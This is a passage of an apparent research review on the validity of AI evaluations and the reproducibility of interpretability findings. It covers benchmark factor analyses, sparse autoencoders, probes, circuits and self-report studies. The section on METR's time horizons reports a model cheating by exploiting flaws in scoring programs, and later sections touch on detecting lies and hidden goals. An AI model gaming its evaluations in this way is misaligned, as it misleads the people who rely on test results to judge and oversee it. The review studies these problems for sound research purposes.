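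The most detailed study of this kind is Kearns's (2025) master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. It uses OpenLLM Leaderboard results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning and language puzzles. Kearns also reviews earlier work by Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Ruan and colleagues. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses a smaller set of well-known models. The table gives the main results.

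| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66% of variance, and one narrower factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | First component with about 80% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% of variance |
| Kearns, raw scores | 4,395 | 19 | One dominant factor with 72% of shared variance |
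| Kearns, transformed scores | 4,395 | 19 | Factors with about 41%, 36% and 14% of shared variance |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because factor analysis often reports a share of only the variance the tests have in common. Even so, the studies disagree about how many capabilities there are. Besides the changing population of models, *ADELE technical blog* attributes this to collections of benchmarks that cover too little. Demand scales fixed in advance, like those of Zhou and colleagues, avoid part of this problem.

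Kearns's results point to another cause, since he got different answers from the same data. He wanted to show that the usual general factor merely reflects model size, the number of adjustable weights in the network. He fitted four versions of a factor model, two to raw scores and two to transformed scores, log((score − c)/(1 − score)), where c is the score from guessing. In one version from each pair, he let size influence the factors.

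With raw scores and no data on model size, one factor dominated. With transformed scores and size included, the factors' shares were 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusory stand-in for size. But the shares were almost the same with transformed scores alone, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation probably caused most of the change. Size also accounted for 47% of the variation in the supposedly illusory factor and 55% of the variation in one of the factors that replaced it.

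Kearns then tested whether his model could predict a subtask it had not seen. For each of the 19 subtasks, he estimated capabilities from the other 18, learned how they relate to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the principal component method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for size alone. His method was the more accurate on 12 subtasks, but its advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that advantage came from a single subtask on sequences of events. Capabilities extracted from scores are clearly better predictors than size, but these results give little reason to prefer one extraction method over the other. The 4,395 models are also not independent of one another.

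### A common factor from scale alone

Benchmark scores can share a general factor even if no general ability underlies them. Suppose five benchmarks test unrelated skills, and developers improve all five whenever they use more data and computing power. Let each standardised score be 0.8 times the standardised scale of training plus an independent remainder. Any two benchmarks will then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the first principal component will account for 71% of the variance, since (1 + 4 × 0.64)/5 = 0.71. Yet the scores will be uncorrelated among models trained at the same scale, and improving one skill directly will not improve the others.

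In Kearns's data, which are roughly comparable to this example, the average rank correlation between subtasks was also 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicts. Size therefore explains some but not most of the common factor. The rest could come from a real shared ability, or from aspects of scale other than model size, such as the amount and quality of training data.

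Ho and colleagues also found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation within three families of Llama models, where models in the same family shared a training recipe. On average, ten times as much computation went with an increase of about 0.39 on their original scale, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart.

The range of models in a sample also affects the correlations. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which inflates correlations when a sample spans both periods. He reports that on four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. The later figure comes from only four models, so the drop is weak evidence that capabilities are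 becoming more distinct. With four models, three components always account for all the variation, so even unrelated scores would produce a large first component.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could produce the correlations it observed. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. In Epoch's data, the first component explained about half the variance. A second component, barely distinguishable from noise, separated models that are good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. These were mostly Claude models, which suggests Anthropic's priorities affected which abilities improved. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

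The correlations would be nearly the same in both worlds, so an experiment on a single model would be more informative than more scores from finished models. Developers could train the model further on programming alone and check whether its legal reasoning also improves. In a contingent world, a general factor can still be useful for prediction as long as developers keep improving all capabilities together.

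### Whether equal steps are equal amounts

Even a single, stable ability might not have meaningful units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. On both scales, the size of the intervals depends on assumptions in the statistical model.

The Rasch formula does not determine whether two gaps in ability are equal. Substituting x = exp(θ) for each ability θ and d = exp(b) for each difficulty b turns the formula into p = x/(x + d). This gives exactly the same probabilities, so no set of answers could favour one version over the other. On the original scale, the three systems in the example have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, so the gap between B and C equals the gap between A and B. On the new scale, their abilities are about 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the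 second gap is 2.7 times the first. This is a concrete case of Michell's complaint that psychologists assume quantities without testing for them.

Changing the scale does not affect rankings or predictions of success, but claims about the pace of progress are less secure. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and that the rate nearly doubled in 2024. That acceleration would look larger if the upper end of the scale were stretched, and might disappear if it were compressed. To relate the units to something outside the scale, the researchers compared capability with time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Hours are much easier to interpret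 than ECI points, provided evaluators agree on what counts as completing a task.

### What counts as success, and what is being tested

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much can depend on that proviso. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

In a hypothetical case, a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds legitimately four times, fails three times, and exploits a flaw in the scoring program three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so this task falls beyond the model's horizon under the first scoring rule and within it under the other two.

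METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the rate Ho and colleagues cite for 2024, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR had also warned in May 2026 that its tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the two larger figures would be doubtful even without the cheating.

As with the attack success rates, the three rules define different quantities, so more attempts would not make their results agree. Someone who wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone assessing whether a model can get around its restrictions may care most about the cheating itself. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as on the others. That is unlikely if it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it.

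In the second case, the score depends on what is being tested. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and software called a harness connects the model to the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in context. The foundation treats the first score as the one for comparing models, but the second is better evidence of what Astra can do with software that suits it.

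Truong and Koyejo recommend treating the model and its surrounding software, or harness, together as the test-taker in such cases. If the harness affects performance, an ability estimate labelled with only the model's name will partly reflect the harness. Their recommendation solves this labelling problem, but developers and regulators often want to know about the model itself, because other people will run it in other harnesses. To estimate the model's contribution, an evaluator would have to test several models with each of several harnesses. If changing the harness raised every model's ability by about the same amount, the model and the harness could have separate scores. If changing the harness changed which model scored highest, no single number for a model could predict its results. Astra's two scores are not enough to show which of these is true.

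### From a score to a claim about use

People usually want to know about work that no benchmark contains, and they combine studies to draw conclusions about it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that combining two sound inferences can produce an unsound one. For example, a benchmark may support the claim that a model can answer legal questions, and a law firm may separately find that its lawyers catch most errors in AI-drafted memos. It doesn't follow that the firm can rely on the model, because the benchmark tested the model alone, while the firm tested a product with a search function and human reviewers.

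Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, Reynolds calls an inference from observed to unobserved cases projectible if it is warranted. Goodman pointed out that every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and otherwise blue. The two hypotheses differ only about unexamined emeralds. In the same way, a high score may fit both "reasons well about law" and "answers legal questions well when the relevant text is supplied". These descriptions imply different results when the model has to find the law itself, so testing it on more questions of the same kind can't show which is right. Reynolds cites a real inference that failed. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented material because of how they had built them, but a later study found such material in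 answers to more than 17% of queries.

He proposes an audit that compares where one study ends with where the next begins. It checks whether the two studies concern the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period, whether their assumptions are compatible, and whether the first reports enough detail for the second. Suppose two models each score 90%, with errors in 10 of 100 memos. The first invents court cases, and reviewers catch 90% of its errors. The second misreads real cases, and reviewers catch 20%. After review, one error remains in the first set and eight in the second. An ability score that perfectly predicted the number of errors each model makes would not predict this difference.

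Reynolds accepts that Kane's account of validity already allows for these checks. He adds a procedure for carrying them out when different organisations produce the evidence. The procedure identifies missing connections but doesn't estimate how large an error they might cause.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, tries to put a number on errors that accumulate within one evaluation. He considers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and divides their evaluation into generating tasks, simulating users and judging results. If V1, V2 and V3 are the shares of valid information that survive each stage, he proposes that

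V_total ≤ V1 × V2 × V3

Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would then leave at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%.

The evidence that each stage has faults is fairly strong. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. In another study, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

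The formula is much weaker than this evidence, and Caban presents it as a heuristic, not a theorem. It treats validity as a fraction that survives each stage, but nobody has measured that fraction for a whole evaluation. He could not estimate V3 for any of the benchmark configurations he examined. The product is also not an upper limit unless the faults are independent. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 30 are badly designed, 20 have an unrealistic simulated user and 25 receive a wrong judgment. Then 70 tasks are sound if all the other faults occur in the badly designed tasks, 42 if the faults are independent, and 25 if no task has more than one fault. An evaluator could find out which case applies by having people check all three stages on the same random sample of tasks.

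## Whether interpretability findings are reproducible

Ability scores can shift with the scoring rule, the harness or the other systems in the sample. Interpretability results may not be steadier, even though researchers can read every number inside the network they study, because they analyze those numbers with tools that they have to train, tune and label. These tools should give the same result when the analysis is repeated, and they should not detect things that aren't there. Even a tool that passes both checks may leave several incompatible explanations of the same network.

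### Training the same instrument twice

Single neurons in a language model are hard to label because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations, x, as a sum of features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, and each z is the strength of that feature on the current text. Training brings the sum close to x while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Many hoped to list all of a model's features this way, and perhaps to use the list to check that the model never lies.

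If the features are properties of the model, a second autoencoder should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back. They matched features between the two autoencoders by each direction, and counted a feature as shared if both directions had the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The two autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features in the small model Pythia 160M and 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

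Training more autoencoders helped only slowly. With nine trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its closest partner in another autoencoder was almost unrelated to it. A researcher who trains one autoencoder and finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the model has none.

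The overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older design, and earlier studies using smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reported that its training runs were robust to two different seeds. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger autoencoders had less overlap. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a complete list of the features in a large model.

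Changing an autoencoder's training text can remove a feature researchers care about. Earlier work found a single direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether they refuse a request. In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tried to express this direction as a combination of a few autoencoder features. They succeeded with an autoencoder trained on chat conversations but not with one trained on general web text. This is understandable, since web pages contain few refusals, but it means the list of features depends partly on the texts researchers chose.

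*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the best defence of autoencoders' reproducibility. For each feature, the paper estimates the probability that a similar one would reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. In a synthetic model, the unstable features were different ways of dividing up the same small region of activation space.

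Suppose, for example, that one autoencoder divides a three-dimensional region along the x, y and z axes, and another divides it along (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also perpendicular and cover the same space. The largest cosine between any of these directions and an axis is 0.67, so under the 0.7 rule the autoencoders share no features, although both have found the same region. Researchers could report the region as a reproducible finding, but they would have to drop the separate labels for its three parts.

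Stable scores do not guarantee stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that several scores barely changed when the training data was cut to a tenth, but concludes that autoencoders that function alike do not necessarily have reproducible features.

### Finding features in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, which was common practice, and wanted to show what could go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar control for AI. Researchers would apply their method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, which have learned nothing, and compute

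p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty such copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes. One set classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random copies. Probes that identified parts of speech passed the test only on the middle layers. A third set predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia 160M. For this task, the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced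 this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

Probes do so well on random networks because those networks still preserve information about the words in the input. If "dreadful" always produces roughly the same pattern, a probe can learn that the pattern goes with bad reviews. The trained BERT may still compute sentiment, but a probe that beats guessing is not evidence that it does. The useful figure is how much more accurate the probe is on the trained network than on the random one.

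Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random versions at every layer tested. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

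In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model, fixing one part of it at or near its random starting values and training the rest. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when a few features had to identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge. "Random" is an overstatement for the mildest version, where a direction could move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, it has a component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, which leaves room for a good deal of learning.

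Their synthetic test is harder to explain away, because they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while another recovered only three features. An autoencoder can therefore recover the true features, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has.

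Some measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues checked whether each feature responded to one word or to many. In the trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, but in the random models they didn't. An earlier study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. The null tests therefore count against the usual scores more than against autoencoders themselves.

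### Predicting refusal and causing it

A result that beats a random network shows that training put some information into the activations, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, using refusal as an example.

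| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | One can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the change works on new prompts |
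| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it works on other prompts |

An association means that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), where h is the activations. An intervention replaces h with chosen values h′, and the researcher compares p(refusal | do(h := h′)) with the original rate. A probe can predict refusal from activations that don't cause it. Suppose an early layer detects violent words, which both changes the activations at a later layer and triggers refusal by a separate route. A probe on the later layer will predict refusal accurately, but changing that layer won't affect refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite real cases in which a probe was accurate but pushing the activations along the same direction didn't reliably change behaviour.

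A probe study can show that a property is decodable, but researchers who write that the model "uses" the property should support that claim with an intervention. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this in their addition study by replacing activations with the fitted helix, which recovered most of the effect.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about the effect of a specific edit, which researchers can test by rerunning the same prompt with the edit in place. It is much harder to show that an edit labelled "harmfulness" changed only harmfulness.

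### Many explanations of one network

Interventions may still not single out one explanation. Interpretability researchers usually express a causal explanation as a circuit, a part of the network that carries out some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that circuits describe how components work together across layers, which a list of features cannot do.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuits are unique by exhaustively searching small networks. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings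 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could implement them. To check each match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. They found 159 ways of mapping the algorithms onto neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

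The problem grew worse as networks got larger, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 for two neurons per layer to 910,000 for five. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to map an algorithm onto the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, so networks with fewer neurons to spare may allow fewer interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

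These counts overstate the disagreement because they include explanations that differ only in which neurons run the same algorithm, which hardly matters for some purposes. But the XOR network also passed the test for two different algorithms, and nobody has shown that large language models don't have this problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a simpler case. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, only B or both reproduces this behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Switching off either neuron alone changes nothing, so a careless researcher might conclude that neither matters. The case also suggests a remedy, which is to set a neuron to a value the input wouldn't give it. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, which a circuit with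 only B would not do. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motions in different terms. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the two theories always make the same predictions, while two circuits that match on the tested prompts may differ on new ones. Researchers who find several circuits could report all of them and look for a prompt or an intervention that distinguishes them.

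### A benchmark for interpretability methods

Until recently, researchers often tested each new interpretability method with their own measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks and models. The tasks include two-digit arithmetic, school science questions and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

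The first part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Researchers keep the circuit C intact and replace activations elsewhere with those from a contrasting prompt. They then compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model favours one of two competing answers, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit behaves like the whole network. Mueller and colleagues calculated this value for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and scored each method by the gap between its results and 1, so a perfect method gets 0. They also trained one model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others.

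The table averages the published gaps over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Average gap (0 is best) | Finding the known circuit, AUROC (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, refined at the inputs | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, basic | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, refined at the activations | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Random circuits | 0.72 | 0.44 |

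Attribution patching uses the network's gradients to estimate how much replacing each connection's signal would change the output. Refined versions compute this estimate in several steps to make it more accurate. Information flow routes keep a connection when the signals at its two ends are similar, without any intervention. The leading methods score far better than random circuits, and Mueller and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of progress.

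The two columns rank the methods differently. Information flow routes found the known circuit as well as the method with the smallest average gap did, but their circuits were far worse at reproducing behaviour. Testing each connection exactly, one at a time, gave the best result for GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John, but scored 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than random. This is weak evidence because there is only one known circuit, but it suggests that reproducing a model's behaviour is different from finding the mechanism behind it, as we would expect from the 85 XOR circuits.

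The second part tests whether chosen features hold a single variable, such as the 1 that people carry when they add. A researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the activations of those features with the ones from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the features hold the carried 1, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

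The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns a set of directions from the researcher's hypothesis. On easy science questions, for the variable that stores the position of the right answer, it averaged 76% across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 54% for selected autoencoder features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 74%, 69% and 55%. On facts about cities, autoencoder features scored 1 to 4 points lower than neurons. This is disappointing, since people developed autoencoders because neurons seemed hard to interpret.

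No method found good evidence of a carried 1. The models may not add by carrying digits, which would fit the helix account of addition, or they may store the carried digit in a form that these methods miss. Because distributed alignment search can search for directions that fit the hypothesis, its success doesn't rule out an incompatible hypothesis that scores equally high. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that sufficiently flexible methods of this kind can find an algorithm even in a random network.

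### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Some researchers have responded to these problems by changing their goal. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built from autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and it cut back its work on autoencoders. In December it announced a wider turn to "pragmatic interpretability". The team would choose proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for real safety problems, and use the simplest method that did well on them, rather than mainly seeking a full account of how the network works.

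This policy makes interpretability methods directly comparable with behavioural ones. If asking a model well-chosen questions reveals a hidden goal as often as an autoencoder does, the autoencoder adds nothing for that purpose. The policy also makes the results of the seed experiments much less worrying, because two autoencoders with different features can both be useful. Paulo and Belrose themselves recommend treating the features as a practical way of dividing up activations. Interpretability also has successes to build on. Joshi and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that concepts extracted from a chess program improved the play of grandmasters.

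Pragmatic work, which judges methods by their usefulness, needs the same null tests, because a probe can do well on a proxy task for the same reason it does well on a random network. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a proxy doesn't show when it will carry over to the real problem. To predict that, researchers need some idea of what caused the success.

If interpretability methods are judged by how well they match behaviour, they also lose much of their value as an independent check on it. Suppose two lie-detecting probes are scored against a judge that reads the model's statements and always marks half-truths as honest. One probe agrees with the judge on 95% of statements, and the other on only 85% because it also detects half-truths. A team choosing by this score would keep the first probe and discard the second, which could have exposed the judge's mistake.

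Researchers can check interpretability methods against the truth when they know it by other means. For example, they might train a model to keep a particular secret and then score methods on whether they recover it, regardless of what the model says. A planted secret may be easier to find than one that a model acquired in ordinary training, so a method that passes this test may still fail on the second kind.

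## Whether internal and behavioural measures agree

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know the right answer and can check a method against it. For most properties nobody knows the right answer, so researchers can check whether different methods agree. But two methods can agree because they share a bias. Two questionnaires, for example, will agree if a model picks the nicest-sounding option in both. Researchers can detect this by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing the results in a matrix, as Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.

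### Reading the matrix

This invented matrix shows correlations between measures of honesty and caution across 100 models. The behavioural tests measure how often a model resists pressure to lie and how often it refuses borderline requests. The model also answers questionnaires about both tendencies, and its probe scores are averages over a fixed set of prompts. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

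| | Honesty, behaviour | Caution, behaviour | Honesty, questionnaire | Caution, questionnaire | Honesty, probe | Caution, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, behaviour | (.85) | | | | | |
| Caution, behaviour | .25 | (.80) | | | | |
| Honesty, questionnaire | .15 | .10 | (.95) | | | |
| Caution, questionnaire | .05 | .20 | .70 | (.95) | | |
| Honesty, probe | .50 | .20 | .10 | .10 | (.80) | |
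| Caution, probe | .20 | .45 | .05 | .15 | .35 | (.75) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) restates, for a study of ergonomics, the rules used here to read the matrix. The reliabilities should be the highest numbers in the matrix, and they are. The next step is to look at the correlations between different measures of the same trait. The behavioural and probe measures correlate at .50 for honesty and .45 for caution, while the questionnaires correlate at no more than .20 with any other measure of the same trait.

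The correlations of .50 and .45 between behaviour and probe scores for the same trait should be higher than two other kinds of correlation. Behaviour and probe scores for different traits correlate only .20, so the agreement is specific to the trait. Scores for honesty and caution correlate .25 when both come from behaviour and .35 when both come from probes, so sharing a method matters less than sharing a trait. The questionnaires fail this second comparison badly, because their scores for honesty and caution correlate .70, which suggests that they mostly measure how a model answers questionnaires.

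If the behavioural test and the probe correlate at .50, a researcher could reasonably treat them as rough measures of the same thing, but not as interchangeable ones, because each accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. With 100 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about .34 to .63. With 25, it runs from about .13 to .75, which is too wide to distinguish a weak correlation from a strong one.

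### How noise hides agreement

Scores from unreliable instruments correlate less strongly than the properties they measure, as happens with people's self-control scores. Psychometricians call this attenuation. The observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

Suppose honesty under pressure and the property that an honesty probe detects have a true correlation of .80, but the pressure test has a reliability of .50 and the probe .40. The observed correlation will be .80 × √(.50 × .40), or about .36. Suppose also that the questionnaires for honesty and caution have a true correlation of .50 and reliabilities of .95. Their observed correlation will be about .48. A reader of the matrix could then conclude that method matters more than trait, although the true correlations show the opposite.

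Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for measurement error, but only if the researcher knows those reliabilities. If she estimated the probe's reliability at .20 instead of .40, the corrected correlation would be 1.13, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

### The matrices researchers have built

No published study appears to have measured several traits by behaviour, questionnaire and probe in the same models. The existing matrices mostly compare methods of one kind. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used two personality questionnaires as its two methods, so a model's tendency to answer questionnaires in a certain way could raise all the correlations. Contreras compared his five scales with the five traits of a human inventory. The largest correlation was .53, and none was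 significant after he corrected for 25 comparisons. He notes that a sample of 25 models has almost no power to test any one correlation.

Two other papers adapt the idea to benchmarks, though neither design includes measurements of a model's internals. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes treating different wordings and languages as methods, for instance by asking about a Bengali idiom in English and in Bengali. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether, among 56 benchmarks, those meant to measure the same concept rank models more similarly than those meant to measure different ones.

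A full study would need to apply all the measurements to the same models and prompts, as the blog post *Behavioral and Mechanistic* recommends for behavioural tests and probes. Independent models are scarce, so it may be more practical to vary the prompts or training of a single model. Until someone does this, the evidence comes from studies that compare two methods at a time.

### Questionnaires and conduct

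Han and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' self-reports diverge from their behaviour. Contreras later found the same using questionnaire items written for language models, and his data can be used to check whether noise explains the divergence. People rated 300 of his 2,500 samples of model behaviour, and three language models rated all 2,500. The reliability of the human ratings ranged from .31 to .62, so even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at no more than .55 to .78.

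Models' self-reports of guardedness, the tendency to refuse and be careful, didn't match people's ratings. The two correlated at −.14, with a confidence interval from −.49 to .16. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. Noise can't explain the mismatch. People's ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other trait, and they agreed fairly well with the language-model judges (.63). Correcting for noise raises even the top of the confidence interval to only about .21.

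The evidence is weaker for boldness. The correlation was .10, but the interval extended to .47, or about .66 after correction, so these data don't rule out substantial agreement.

Contreras also wrote questions in which the model chooses what it would do in a scenario. Rankings from these were unrelated to rankings from ordinary agree-or-disagree items on the same traits (an average correlation of −.07), so a matrix may need to treat the two kinds of questionnaire as separate methods. Language-model judges may also share a method with the questionnaires. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with the user, self-report correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but .18 with people's. The difference was only just significant (p = .04, without correction for multiple tests), but if a researcher used such judges to score the behavioural tests, the scores could agree with a questionnaire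 even where human ratings would not.

### Ratings and probes

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, came closest to a matrix that includes internal measures. They studied four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each state, they trained a probe on answers a model wrote when given opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. They then recorded 100 conversations per model and asked the model at every turn to rate the state from 0 to 9.

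The probes passed a behavioural check. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, another language model could usually tell which of two answers better expressed the state, with accuracies from 63% to 97%. However, the ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from just before the question. In the combinations of model and state with a significant positive association, these scores explained 2.0% of the variation in the rating on average, compared with 13.6% for scores taken as the model began to answer.

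The question itself had changed the activations, moving the probe score by a median of about three standard deviations compared with the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous answer moved the score just as far, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about feelings. This may help explain why, in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a questionnaire predicted sycophancy only when the model took it in the same session as the task.

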